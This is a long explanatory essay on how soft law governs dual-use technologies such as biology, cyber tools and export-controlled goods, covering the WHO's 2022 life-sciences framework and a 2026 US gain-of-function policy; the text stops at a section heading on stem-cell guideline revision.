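# International soft-law governance of dual-use technologies and its transfer to AI

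## What soft law and dual-use technology are, and why states combine them

International soft law consists of norms that states, professions or companies accept without being legally bound by them, such as guidelines, codes of conduct, declarations and pledges. Hard law consists of treaties, statutes and regulations, which are legally binding. A dual-use technology has beneficial uses, but people can also use it to cause serious harm. The term also covers materials and knowledge. Standard examples are DNA synthesis, uranium enrichment and software for breaking into computers.

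Governments handle much dual-use technology through soft law. Some forty states coordinate their exports of sensitive goods through shared lists that no treaty backs. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes guidance on dangerous biological research but cannot enforce it. Companies that sell synthetic DNA check customers' orders under a protocol they wrote themselves. Binding treaties also exist, especially for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but they leave much of the everyday handling of the technology to national law and voluntary texts. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* describes how soft law again took the central role when governments turned to artificial intelligence (AI). Whether the earlier experience applies to AI depends partly on what soft law is and why states keep choosing it.

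### Obligation, precision and delegation

A text is usually called soft law if it is not legally binding. This test is easy to apply, but it ignores how much a text requires, and a binding treaty can require almost nothing of its parties. For example, Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges the parties to pursue disarmament negotiations "in good faith", but nobody can say exactly when a state has failed to do so.

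Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, split legal force into three dimensions. Obligation means that a rule legally binds a state or other actor, so that its conduct is subject to the general rules and procedures of international law, including the duty to make reparation for a breach. Precision means that the rule unambiguously defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation means that the parties have given a third party, such as a court or an agency, authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and possibly make further rules. Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently. A national statute that caps emissions of a pollutant is high on all three. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise, but its signatories made clear that it was not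 a treaty by ruling out its registration with the United Nations.

Dual-use instruments differ widely in obligation, precision and delegation, though rating them takes some judgement. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a treaty, so its obligation is high. Its precision is moderate at best, because it prohibits biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification but doesn't list them. It delegates very little, since it has no inspectorate. The control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group of some forty states, are not legally binding, but they specify goods down to technical performance thresholds. No outside body judges whether members have applied them. The WHO's 2022 framework for the life sciences is low on obligation and precision, and it delegates little because the WHO can advise governments but cannot rule on what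 they do.

Company pledges fit the scheme least well, because it came from the study of relations between states. One example is the screening protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of DNA manufacturers. Members owe no state anything under the protocol, it prescribes fairly exact steps, and the companies apply it themselves.

Precision matters more in rules between states than in national law. National law can use vague standards such as "due care" because courts decide what they mean case by case. Abbott and colleagues point out that such courts are rare internationally, so the actors whose conduct is at issue usually interpret imprecise norms themselves. This is a persistent problem for principle-based oversight, which sets out aims and duties in general terms and leaves those who run or supervise the work to apply them. List-based control, where an item's presence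 on a fixed list triggers oversight, largely avoids this problem but misses anything not yet listed.

Scholars disagree about which of these weaknesses makes a text "soft". Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal count an arrangement as soft if it is weak on any one dimension, which would include the Biological Weapons Convention. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, adopt their definition. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, call that a minority view and classify a text by whether it is binding. This narrower usage is more practical for dual-use technology because it leaves open whether a binding text is vague or a voluntary one strict, so both can be investigated. Under it, the convention is hard law with weak machinery, and the other three instruments are soft law.

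Even the narrower test leaves some cases unclear. President Carter signed the SALT II arms treaty with the Soviet Union in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. The Reagan administration told Moscow that it would not pursue ratification, yet it followed the treaty's rules for as long as the Soviet Union did, which Guzman and Meyer report was several years. Diplomats would call such a commitment politically binding, meaning that a state treats it as owed to other states although no court can enforce it. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, is now studying non-legally binding agreements. Its drafting committee proposed five draft conclusions on them in June 2026, as the committee's chair, Fife (2026), reported. According to ICLRC, a legal research centre, the Commission wants to help states tell such agreements from treaties and does not plan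 to convert them into treaties.

### Military use, misuse and accident

"Dual-use" is also ambiguous. The European Commission applies the term to items that have both civil and military uses, and US export regulations define it in much the same way. In biology, its meaning has shifted. Harris (2016), in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, cites a 2004 US National Academy of Sciences report that described the dilemma as one of technologies that serve human betterment but that bioterrorists could misuse. A University of Maryland group that included Harris broadened the term to include well-intentioned research that accidentally causes harm.

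Military use, deliberate misuse and accidents call for different instruments. Export controls mainly address military use. They can keep a machine tool or a pathogen culture from a foreign weapons programme, but they do little about a careless laboratory at home. Customer screening by DNA manufacturers addresses misuse, particularly by individuals and small groups. Biosafety guidance addresses accidents, and a state weapons programme could comply with it fully and still operate. Judging whether an instrument works therefore requires knowing which hazard its drafters meant to address.

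Trump, Cummings and colleagues (2026), in *Governing the AI–biotech convergence*, separate security (deliberate misuse) from safety (unintended harm) for a similar reason, to keep specific threats from being lost in general anxiety. One of their examples shows how small a change can make a useful tool dangerous. Researchers took an AI system for drug discovery that normally steers away from toxic compounds and reversed its objective. Within hours it had generated 40,000 toxic molecules, including a nerve agent. These were computer designs, not working weapons, and Trump and colleagues stress that scarce data and the need for laboratory validation still limit such misuse. But a list of controlled goods would hardly have caught the change, because the system was originally an ordinary pharmaceutical tool.

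In the preface to the volume that Harris edited, the physicist Robert Rosner observes that governments broadly accept the need to restrict access to nuclear-weapons technology but have no such consensus on biology or information technology. Many biologists oppose limits on publishing their findings, and governments routinely break into each other's networks. Investigators also have some means of tracing radioactive material to its origin, but they may never establish who launched a cyberattack, which weakens deterrence and makes any rule hard to enforce. These differences probably help explain why nuclear technology is covered by a treaty backed by inspectors, while the newer fields rely more on voluntary texts.

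### Why governments leave a text non-binding

The most obvious reason is speed. States bargain long and hard over binding text, and a treaty must then be ratified nationally, which in the United States can require Senate approval. States can agree to a non-binding declaration with less caution and without ratification.

States also use soft law to protect their sovereignty. Rules on dual-use technology reach into weapons programmes, intelligence work and profitable industries, where governments least want an outside body to review their decisions. Shaffer and Pollack, who collect the arguments for and against soft law, report that its defenders also claim states may promise more in a voluntary text than in a treaty because they are less worried about enforcement.

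States may also choose soft law because they are uncertain about the technology. Under what Guzman and Meyer call the delegation theory, states choose soft law when they doubt that today's rule will still be a good one tomorrow. Because the penalty for departing from the text is lighter, a state can more easily break with an outdated rule and push the others towards a better one without a formal renegotiation. The lighter penalty also makes cheating easier, so soft law is the better choice only where the gains from useful departures outweigh the losses from opportunistic ones.

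The loss-avoidance theory of soft law starts from the fact that international sanctions destroy value. When a firm breaks a contract and pays damages, the other side receives the money. When a state breaks a treaty, it loses reputation and may suffer retaliation, but the injured state gains nothing that offsets this. Making a text binding therefore deters some violations but increases the states' combined loss from those that still occur. Suppose that a binding text cuts the chance of a breach from 20 to 15 per cent but doubles the combined loss from a breach. The expected loss then rises by half (0.15 × 2 against 0.20 × 1), and two sensible governments would leave the text non-binding. If it cut the chance of a breach to below 10 per cent, the expected loss would fall and they would make the text binding.

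Guzman and Meyer also mention simple coordination, where everyone wants to follow the rule once it exists. This describes technical standards but not most dual-use controls, because a supplier who sells what the others withhold gets the sale. Guzman and Meyer's fourth explanation is that international tribunals have influence through rulings that formally bind only the parties to a case. It explains little about dual-use technology because the field has so few tribunals.

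Finally, actors other than states can take part in soft law. Companies, scientific academies and professional bodies can write, sign and carry out a code directly, whereas a treaty applies to a DNA manufacturer only after a legislature has acted. This is important for dual-use technology because private actors hold much of the expertise and many of the goods.

### The case that soft law is what remains when states will not be bound

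All of these reasons can also be read less favourably. The jurist Prosper Weil held that soft obligations are "simply not law at all". Jan Klabbers argued that administrations can use them as a smokescreen for exercising power at the citizen's expense. Guzman, writing alone, found it puzzling that states, which have few ways to enforce any promise, so often design their agreements in ways that make their promises even less credible.

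In Shaffer and Pollack's account of the rationalist theory of hard law, states tend to choose binding rules when cooperation brings large benefits, the potential for opportunism is high, and the damage from it would be great. Much dual-use technology seems to meet these conditions, which suggests that governments that settle for guidelines do not want to be held to them. A comparison with business supports this inference. Large firms sign non-binding letters of intent while negotiating a deal, but they rarely leave an important final agreement unenforceable, whereas states often do.

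Shaffer and Pollack argue that states unhappy with an existing treaty sometimes promote a new non-binding text to blur or undermine it, a problem that defenders of soft law tend to overlook. Their main case is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food, in which each side favoured the forum and instruments that suited its position. They expect this tactic wherever powerful states disagree and the choice of rule decides who gains. Soft law also loses its supposed advantages under these conditions, because delegates stop exchanging information and start bargaining.

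Soft law can influence what states do even when sceptics are right about their motives for using it, as they often are. Abbott and colleagues note that even non-binding declarations can, over time, shape how states act and what they expect of one another, and so lead to customary law or firmer agreements. Under SALT II, the United States and the Soviet Union kept for years to limits that neither was legally bound to observe, though each could see that if it stopped complying, the other would too.

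In deciding what to measure, it helps to separate compliance from effectiveness, a distinction Shaffer and Pollack take from the legal scholar Kal Raustiala. Compliance means that behaviour matches the rule, and effectiveness means that the rule caused the behaviour. A company that pledges to continue what it already does will comply perfectly without the pledge having any effect, whereas a laboratory may have changed its behaviour a great deal to meet even half of a demanding guideline.

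### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

The most common argument for soft law in technology policy is that legislation lags behind technology. Legislatures write statutes for the technology of their time, and those statutes fit later technology poorly. Lawyers call this the pacing problem. Marchant, Bazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Emerging Technology Governance for Guiding Quantum Technology*, find it in biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI. In each field, regulators had to stretch older laws to cover the new technology, while industry bodies, think tanks and standard-setters filled the gaps with voluntary programmes.

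Faster legislation would not fully solve this problem. As the British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980, a technology is easy to control early on, but nobody yet knows what harms to prevent. By the time the harms are plain, firms, institutions and habits have grown up around the technology, which makes change slow and expensive. Trump and colleagues see this pattern in CRISPR gene editing, which moved from basic discovery to widespread use while the regulatory debate lagged. They expect AI design tools to leave even less time for deliberation. A government that restricts a technology early may forgo medicines and push research to laxer countries, but if it waits, it may no longer be able to shape the outcome.

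With soft law, drafters can issue a provisional text early, with little effort, and plan to revise it in light of new science and experience, a process called iterative revision. Trump and colleagues contrast the Biological Weapons Convention with the screening of DNA orders. They say any update to the convention needs the consensus of more than 180 parties, whereas companies that screen orders can adopt a better detection method as soon as someone identifies a new threat.

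Their broader claim, that soft law has managed the risks of biotechnology more effectively than hard law, deserves some caution. They say voluntary industry standards cover more of the sector, but concede in the same article that these standards do not cover all the relevant actors, and a malicious customer would go to a manufacturer outside the scheme. Soft law also answers only half of Collingridge's dilemma, because it makes early action easier but gives nobody the power to dislodge a technology once it is entrenched.

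### Experimentalist governance

Being able to revise a text is of little use unless the parties have a way to learn what to revise. Experimentalist governance is the most developed proposal for how they can do this. In a repeating cycle, the parties jointly set broad goals, apply them with local discretion, report the results, undergo peer review and then revise. Sabel and Zeitlin argue that this suits transnational fields especially well, because no sovereign has the authority to set common goals there, and local conditions vary too much for uniform fixed rules.

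De Burca, Keohane and Sabel (2014), in *Global Experimentalist Governance*, describe the cycle in five steps and illustrate it with the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer:

1. Those concerned discuss a problem that they broadly recognise as shared. States agreed that certain chemicals threatened the ozone layer, but not on the size of the risk or on whether industry could find substitutes.
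2. They write a framework with open-ended goals. The protocol set a first schedule of reductions, made exceptions for essential uses, and required the parties to reassess the controls every four years.
3. People with local knowledge carry it out and have wide discretion in how. Developing countries set up national ozone units, which planned the phase-out sector by sector, while committees of users, regulators and standard-setters visited plants and examined alternatives.
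4. Results flow back for comparison and peer review. Governments reported their production and trade each year, and an expert panel oversaw the technical committees.
5. The parties revise goals and practices in the light of that review. Committees could allow exemptions or more time, and the parties could add chemicals to the controlled list through a light procedure.

The five steps depend on one another. Open-ended principles have no content until someone applies them locally, so inclusive engagement, the participation of those affected in drafting and applying a text, is part of the mechanism as well as a matter of fairness. The review draws on what these participants learn, and it would be pointless if nobody could change the text afterwards. A regime that stops after publishing general principles has taken two of the five steps, and De Burca and colleagues insist that an arrangement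 must have all five to count.

A penalty default often backs the cycle. This is an outcome that none of the parties wants and that follows if they refuse to cooperate. For example, the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside it, and reluctant governments faced threats of sanctions or of losing financial support. A single large market or a consumer boycott can have the same effect. The United States, for instance, shuts out tuna caught in ways that break its rules.

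De Burca and colleagues hypothesize four conditions for success. First, governments must be unable to write a complete set of rules and monitor compliance, since otherwise they would do that. Second, they must still agree on basic principles. The model is unlikely to succeed where conflict over gains and losses is sharp, no penalty default works, and mistakes are serious and irreversible. Third, civil society must help set the agenda or solve problems. Fourth, key actors must face a penalty if they hold out by using a veto or protecting their established interests.

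Dual-use technology easily meets the condition of uncertainty, but the other conditions are harder to meet. If Rosner is right, states disagree about basic principles in biology and cyber operations. An engineered pathogen might leave no second round in which to apply the lessons of the first. The Wassenaar group decides by consensus, so any participant can block a change to its lists. The worked example, the Montreal Protocol, is a treaty with precise, binding controls backed by trade measures. Its widely acknowledged success therefore shows what the cycle can do when hard law supports it, but much less about what guidelines can do alone.

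### The main non-binding instruments outside AI

Export-control groups admit a new member only if all existing members agree, whereas UN guidelines address every state and have no procedure for joining.

| Instrument | Issuer | Year | Technology | Who may join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group control lists | Participating governments | 1985 (group founded) | Chemical and biological materials and equipment | States that the members admit by consensus |
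| Missile Technology Control Regime guidelines | Participating governments | 1987 | Missiles, drones and their parts | States that the members admit by consensus |
| Wassenaar Arrangement control lists | Participating governments | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods, including some cyber tools | States that the members admit by consensus |
| Space Debris Mitigation Guidelines | UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space | 2007 | Satellites and launch vehicles | No accession; addressed to all states and international organisations |
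| Harmonized Screening Protocol | International Gene Synthesis Consortium | 2009 | Synthetic DNA | Gene-synthesis companies and organisations |
| Norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace | UN Group of Governmental Experts | 2015 | Information and communications technology | No accession; addressed to all UN members |
| Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines | Tianjin University, Johns Hopkins University and the InterAcademy Partnership | 2021 | Life sciences | Any scientist, institution or government may adopt them |
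| Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences | WHO | 2022 | Life sciences | No accession; addressed to governments, institutions, funders and scientists |
| Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States | States in a process led by France and the United Kingdom | 2025 | Commercial cyber-intrusion tools | States |

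## How general principles are turned into oversight of research

Principle-based oversight requires someone to turn a general aim into a decision about a particular experiment. The WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) explains how to do this for dual-use biology, with a role for everyone from laboratory scientists to health ministries. It builds on the WHO's 2010 guidance, which focused on infectious agents and toxins. The 2022 framework covers the life sciences generally and the fields now merging with them, including chemistry, neuroscience and AI, and it addresses accidents as well as deliberate misuse. The WHO describes it as the first global framework of its kind but says it does not prescribe specific standards.

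### Nine values and their commitments

The framework starts from nine values, which the WHO based on its 2021 guidance on human genome editing: health, safety and security; responsible stewardship of science; integrity; fairness; openness, transparency, honesty and accountability; inclusiveness and collaboration; social justice; intergenerational justice; and public education, engagement and empowerment. Few people would object to any of these values, and most of the usable guidance is in the commitments that the WHO attaches to each one.

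Responsible stewardship, which has the most detailed commitments, calls for reviewers from several disciplines to look for reasonably foreseeable harm from accidents or misuse. They should ask whether the risks are proportionate to the benefits, whether less risky research could be equally useful, and whether the scientists should change the design or the publication plan. Fairness requires confidential channels for reporting unsafe work, and protection for both the person who reports and the accused. Under openness, scientists should share what they know about risks, and institutions should carry out regular audits. In rare cases, a journal may leave out part of a paper if it tells readers it has done so. Social justice includes giving scientists in poorer countries training and a say in governance.

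An outside auditor could check some of these commitments quite easily, for example by finding out whether a laboratory has a confidential reporting channel or when it was last audited. Another commitment, that research should fit "societal values, needs and expectations", is much harder to check.

The values can also conflict. The WHO gives the example of safety and openness, which conflict when a finding would help other scientists but might also help someone who wants to cause harm. Its checklists offer no single way to resolve such a conflict. Instead, the WHO tells users to take local circumstances into account and to decide through an open and accountable process.

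### Three pillars and a task for each actor

The WHO groups the practical work under three pillars. Biosafety prevents people from accidentally being exposed to biological agents or releasing them. Laboratory biosecurity protects agents, data and equipment from theft, loss and unauthorised access. Oversight of dual-use research deals with legitimate work whose results someone could later misuse. A published method, for example, can pose this risk even if the laboratory is safe and secure.

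Many countries have biosafety laws and several have biosecurity laws, but the WHO found in 2022 that few had legislation or regulations that dealt explicitly with dual-use research. It proposes managing all three areas together, partly because a country can build on what it already has. For instance, an existing biosafety committee could also examine research proposals for potential misuse.

The WHO calls scientists the first line of control and their institutions the second, while governments set the standards that everyone must meet. It also assigns work to funders, publishers, companies and others, and gives examples of tools some of them already use.

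| Actor | Main task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| National governments | Set legal duties and minimum standards | The UK Health and Safety Executive registers organisations that do genetic modification and must approve certain types of work |
| Scientists | Assess risks before and during the work, and report new ones | The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences wrote a biosecurity code of conduct |
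| Research institutions | Check the scientists' own assessments | The German Research Foundation asks institutions that it funds to set up committees on security-relevant research |
| Funders | Make risk management a condition of grants | The Wellcome Trust and two UK research councils require grant holders to comply with risk-related regulations |
| Publishers and editors | Review manuscripts for potential misuse | Several life-science editors announced in 2003 that their journals would begin such reviews |
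| Companies | Manage risks in their own work and in what they sell or license | A patent holder can limit what a licensee may do with an invention |

The WHO wants several lines of control, and one of its case studies shows why. In 2002 an American laboratory reported making poliovirus by chemical synthesis. A US defence research agency had paid for the work, and no outside body had reviewed its ethics before the experiments began. The lead researcher later said that his team's manuscript had discussed the ethics and the security risks, but that editors at the journal *Science* had demanded that the team remove those passages. The journal defended publication by saying that the paper had gone through its usual peer review.

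The WHO's checklists have scientists, institutions and funders each judge whether the benefits of the research outweigh its risks and whether it should go ahead. They do not specify whose judgment prevails if the three disagree. In practice, the funder can refuse to pay and the institution can refuse permission, so the most cautious reviewer may well decide the outcome.

### From a value to a procedure

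The framework contains seven checklists, for governments, scientists, research institutions, funders, publishers, civil society and the private sector. All seven follow the same six steps. The user first collects information about risks and benefits. For example, a government might check whether it has an inventory of dual-use research in its laboratories, and a scientist might ask whether a different organism or method would make the experiment safer. The remaining steps are to identify the values and goals at stake, work out who else is affected or responsible, choose tools in proportion to the risk, put them into effect with a realistic budget and timetable, and review whether they worked.

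The WHO shows how a country might choose among tools by scoring them against its goals. In its example, government requirements for oversight and reporting receive three plus signs for reducing opportunities for misuse, and a scientific society's code of conduct receives two. The scores are illustrative, so they are not evidence that one tool works better than the other, but they do show that the WHO never expected codes of conduct to be enough on their own.

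The six steps partly resemble the experimentalist cycle that De Burca and colleagues describe, in which local experience leads to revision. But in the WHO's version, users largely review their own work. Countries do not have to report to one another or let peers examine their results, so one ministry may learn nothing from another's mistakes.

### A worked case: a gene drive against black rats

The WHO tries out its approach on seven invented scenarios. In one, an ecologist called "Scientist Y" wants to use a gene drive against black rats, an invasive species. An animal passes this kind of genetic alteration to far more than the usual half of its offspring, so it can spread through a wild population. In theory, Y's design would eliminate 98 per cent of the rats in a population within three years. Y has finished the modelling and some preliminary studies but has not built the complete gene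 drive.

Y reads about severe damage from black rats in another country and plans a second laboratory and an eventual release there. When Y is ready to build the drive and test it in rats, it is unclear who must approve the experiment. Y asks the home country's invasive species authority, but its officials do not know whether the proposal is their responsibility and cannot tell Y whom else to ask.

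According to the WHO's advice, Y should have considered, before committing to a gene drive, whether the need was real and whether a less risky method of controlling rats would work. Y should also have informed the local government and sought authorisation before setting up the second laboratory.

During the laboratory work, Y has to ask how to prevent modified rats from escaping, whether the gene drive is stable, and whether the rats could spread it to another species by interbreeding. Y must also find out what role black rats now play in the local food web. Institutions and funders should require training in ecological risks, and the government should carry out regular checks.

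Before any field trial, the two governments have to settle what agreements they need with each other and with neighbouring countries. They should ask whether the site is isolated enough, since a small island would limit the gene drive's spread, and whether the responsible biosafety authority has received notice. The Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on living modified organisms, covers gene drives, but not every country has joined it. Residents will want to know who is liable for damage and whether anyone has consulted indigenous communities. The WHO says that communities should give their authorisation before a trial or a release.

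It would be too late to ask most of these questions after a gene drive has been released. The WHO warns that an attempt to recall one is unlikely to work, so governments should confirm before the release that there is money to repair any damage.

This procedure is fairly demanding and would probably have spared Y some wasted effort, but it leaves open the central decision of whether to release the drive. The commitment to preserve biodiversity supports the release, because invasive rats kill native wildlife, but it also counts against releasing something that might permanently damage the ecosystem. Intergenerational justice does not settle the decision either, since future generations could benefit from removing the rats but suffer from an unforeseen effect of the drive.

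The principles also do not settle who may refuse a release. An island's people might welcome the release of a gene drive while a neighbouring state that the drive could reach opposes it. The WHO wants both consulted, but it gives no rule for choosing between them and no threshold for acceptable uncertainty. Two careful committees could therefore follow every step of the framework and reach opposite decisions.

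### The Tianjin Guidelines and the individual scientist

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021 have the narrower purpose of helping countries and institutions write or amend codes of conduct for scientists. They grew out of earlier work by China and Pakistan and took inspiration from the Hague Ethical Guidelines for chemistry. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) lists their ten elements: ethical standards, laws and norms, responsible conduct of research, respect for research participants, management of the research process, education and training, dissemination of findings, public engagement, the role of institutions, and international cooperation.

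Much of the Tianjin Guidelines overlaps with the WHO's nine values. The main difference is whom they address. The Tianjin Guidelines focus on scientists' behavior and mention institutions as one element among ten, while the WHO assigns duties to many kinds of actors and treats codes of conduct as one tool that scientists can use.

A code is most useful when a danger appears during the research. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control pest mice reported that they had unexpectedly made the mousepox virus more virulent. A review of the original proposal could easily have missed the danger, because the researchers had not intended that result. In such a case, a lot depends on whether the person doing the experiment recognises the problem and tells someone.

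Scientists first need some training. The WHO reports that many life scientists have no biosecurity training and do not know the Biological Weapons Convention, and that the problem is worse in poorer countries. Even well-trained scientists need somebody to report to. Scientist Y was conscientious enough to seek permission, but the officials did not know their own responsibilities, and a better code of conduct would not have helped them.

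### What lists miss and why principles divide reviewers

No list of dangerous pathogens would have covered the rat gene drive, because a rat is not a pathogen. Lists still have practical advantages, as earlier American policy shows. That policy focused on fifteen listed agents and seven types of experiment, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or a vaccine ineffective. The seven types came from the Fink Report, which the US National Research Council published in 2004.

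Figures in *Antipodal Biosecurity?* (Smith and Kamradt-Scott, 2014) show how little work this required. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, was supporting more than 50,000 projects a year. Fewer than 800 of them, under 2 per cent, involved a listed agent, and after review the NIH designated ten as dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate research that someone could misapply to do harm with little or no modification. A researcher could quickly find out whether the policy applied, and two universities with the same project would normally get the same answer.

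The low numbers are reassuring only if the list continues to cover dangerous work. Drafters usually add an item after someone has recognised the hazard, so new techniques are not covered at first. A list of harmful organisms can also miss experiments that make a harmless organism dangerous. The WHO warns that the speed of the science can quickly make lists outdated and suggests overarching rules flexible enough for new technologies. In its British example, which combines such flexibility with legal force, every organisation that does genetic modification must have an internal committee that reviews risk assessments and can refuse permission.

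Judging each project on its merits has a different weakness. Reviewers must compare the benefits and risks of research before they know its results. They have to decide who should benefit, over what period, and how to measure the benefit, and the WHO acknowledges that their answers will depend on value judgements. The problem is greatest in basic research, where useful or harmful applications may be decades away. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, and the US National Academies tried two qualitative assessment methods and concluded that they were good for structured discussion of security risks. Such discussion can still end in disagreement. In February 2026 the WHO noted that there was still no international standard for weighing the risks and benefits of dual-use research.

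Reviewers may also have conflicts of interest. Smith and Kamradt-Scott argue that scientists, like other interest groups, prefer to regulate themselves, and call for independent panels that include social and political expertise. During the dispute over whether to publish experiments on the transmissibility of bird flu, critics accused both the US biosecurity advisory board and the WHO of conflicts of interest.

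### The United States moves from agents to outcomes

In July 2026 the US government adopted the Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research, which relies on case-by-case judgement and carries penalties. It replaced a series of policies, the latest from 2024, that had relied mainly on lists. According to a legal summary published by Mondaq, the new policy can apply to research on any biological agent.

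The policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and much of it is harmless. A project counts as dangerous if it seeks, achieves or runs a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, and could also cause significant negative consequences for society. A project that could only potentially produce such an outcome may still receive funding after a review.

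Lead researchers first judge whether a project might fall under the policy, and must attest to that judgement in writing before they apply for a federal grant. If it might, they and their institution weigh its risks and benefits before submitting the proposal. If the agency is interested, they prepare a fuller assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. An independent body must then confirm that the project is not of the prohibited kind, which even a good safety plan cannot make acceptable. If a project that has passed this review later appears to meet the definition, the researchers must stop immediately and notify the government within 24 hours. An institution that violates the policy can lose its grant and up to five years of eligibility, and a false certification may lead to a lawsuit.

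The government has dropped the list of agents, kept a list of seven outcomes and added an open question about consequences. Wain-Hobson points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the outcomes already appeared in the Fink Report. Wain-Hobson, who supports the policy, welcomes individual review of borderline cases because no number of lists could cover everything biologists might do.

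Other scientists fear that the wording is too vague to apply consistently. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long called for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

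The article also indicates how officials might apply such terms. In 2025, after a presidential order against dangerous gain-of-function research, agencies suspended 40 projects, which remain suspended. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and officials also halted some antibody research. These suspensions came before the new policy, so neither its wording nor its review procedure caused them, but they suggest that a broad category can include research that many specialists consider low-risk.

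Much will depend on the instructions that federal agencies issue. They have up to 120 days, a deadline that falls in November 2026. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that they adopt defined, objective criteria for what counts as dangerous. Such criteria would make decisions more consistent, but each one would bring back some of the rigidity of a list.

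The workload of institutions with federal funding will grow because they must now examine all their proposed and current life-science research, whereas the older policy covered only a small fraction of it. Privately funded research remains largely outside the policy, although institutions must monitor some of it. The government wants Congress to pass legislation covering the rest.

Unlike the WHO's framework, the American system has a body whose decisions are final and a penalty for ignoring them. In 2014, Smith and Kamradt-Scott recommended making review a condition of funding, arguing that this gives governments leverage over scientists who depend on grants and lets them intervene before there are any results to suppress. But the American policy is poor evidence of the WHO's influence, because its categories come from an American report that predates both WHO texts. A penalty also doesn't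 make a vague definition clearer, and may simply lead cautious universities to avoid any borderline research.

### Signs of use, and a score of 1.9

There is little evidence that anyone has changed their practice because of the WHO's framework. Uganda has served as a pilot country, but the WHO's announcement, *Piloting of the global guidance framework for the responsible use*, explains only why the merging of biotechnology and AI calls for care and reports no results. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (Zhang, 2026) names Uganda, Denmark and the United States as examples of national action and stresses how much they differ in scope, legal authority and capacity. The WHO has produced an online course, and in February 2026 it was still preparing a tool to help countries evaluate how they apply the framework.

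Publishers have gone further on their own initiative, though without a common approach. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* reports on a September 2025 meeting with journal publishers, editors and a preprint publisher. Some journals ask authors to declare possible misuse, and some send difficult papers to experts or senior staff. The participants said that definitions of dual-use research differ and that work involving AI is difficult to judge. They also saw alternative routes to publication as a weakness, since an author whose paper raises concerns at one journal can take it elsewhere. They called for more uniform assessment.

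African countries scored an average of 1.9 out of 100 for their oversight of dual-use research of concern in the 2026 Africa Health Security Index, according to SABC News. They averaged 18.2 for biosafety and 14.9 for biosecurity. Only ten countries had put national biosafety laws or regulations into effect, and fourteen had established them for biosecurity.

The score of 1.9 measures national oversight, whatever its origin. A government that had never read the WHO's framework could score as badly as one that had tried to apply it and run out of money. The score also covers a single year, so without an earlier figure it cannot show whether oversight has improved since 2022. Africa's biosecurity score has risen since 2021, when it was 6, but this is not clear evidence of the framework's effect, because governments were investing heavily in laboratories after the COVID-19 pandemic. Measuring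 the framework's contribution would require comparing countries that piloted it with similar countries that did not, before and after the pilots.

The low score has other plausible causes. Wilmot James of Brown University's Pandemic Center told reporters that many laboratories built during the pandemic now need better security systems and that training staff will take a long time. A guideline does not fund security systems or training. Still, the score shows that publishing a framework was not enough to bring about oversight across the continent within four years. US funding rules may now add some pressure, because US agencies must check that a foreign institution can provide adequate oversight before they fund work there that could threaten public health or security.

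### Guidance that leaves action to states

Complaints that the WHO's guidance is vague predate the 2022 framework. Smith and Kamradt-Scott called the 2010 version "anodyne". They said it acknowledged the WHO's important leadership role and then left the matter to each country. In their view, the WHO had neither the resources nor the will to govern research, so states had to act on their own. But they did not think states should delegate the task to researchers and their institutions. When Australia considered doing so, they predicted that the arrangement would be burdensome and hard to enforce.

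Zhang considers the lack of enforcement the main limitation of the WHO's 2022 text, but rates the text highly suitable for poorer countries because the WHO designed it to be adapted. This rating is Zhang's judgment, not a measured result. The evidence for this kind of oversight is also limited because, by Zhang's classification, the support for national governance structures and institutional review comes from agreement among authoritative documents, not from studies of whether these measures reduce harm.

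The WHO responds that the framework is a starting point, which it intends to revise and which countries must adapt to their own needs. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of vagueness. The 2022 text has checklists and worked scenarios that a ministry with no rules could use to find out what it lacks. It would also be hard to write a single detailed standard that suited both a country with several high-containment laboratories and a country with none.

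The defence is weaker where research crosses borders, as another of the WHO's scenarios shows. Two teams collaborate on influenza research that could produce a more dangerous strain. One works in a country that requires risk assessments and reports, and the other in a country with few such rules. They do the animal experiments in the second country, where they don't have to report the details, and neither government learns that they have created more harmful strains. If they chose the location to escape the stricter rules, the WHO would call it "ethics dumping". It proposes an international minimum standard for oversight as a remedy, but the framework does not provide one.

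## How the texts are revised as the technology changes

The WHO responds to criticism that its 2022 framework is vague partly by promising to revise it. The value of such a promise depends on the arrangements for keeping it. Someone must notice that a text no longer fits the technology, someone must write the new version, and a body with authority must adopt it. The drafters must also decide whom to consult, and users must learn of the change before they can apply it.

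Revision works very differently in stem cell research and export control. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), a professional society with nearly 5,000 members, rewrites its guidelines every few years through expert committees. The 42 governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement amend their control lists every December, and any one of them can block an amendment.

### How the stem cell society revises its guidelines

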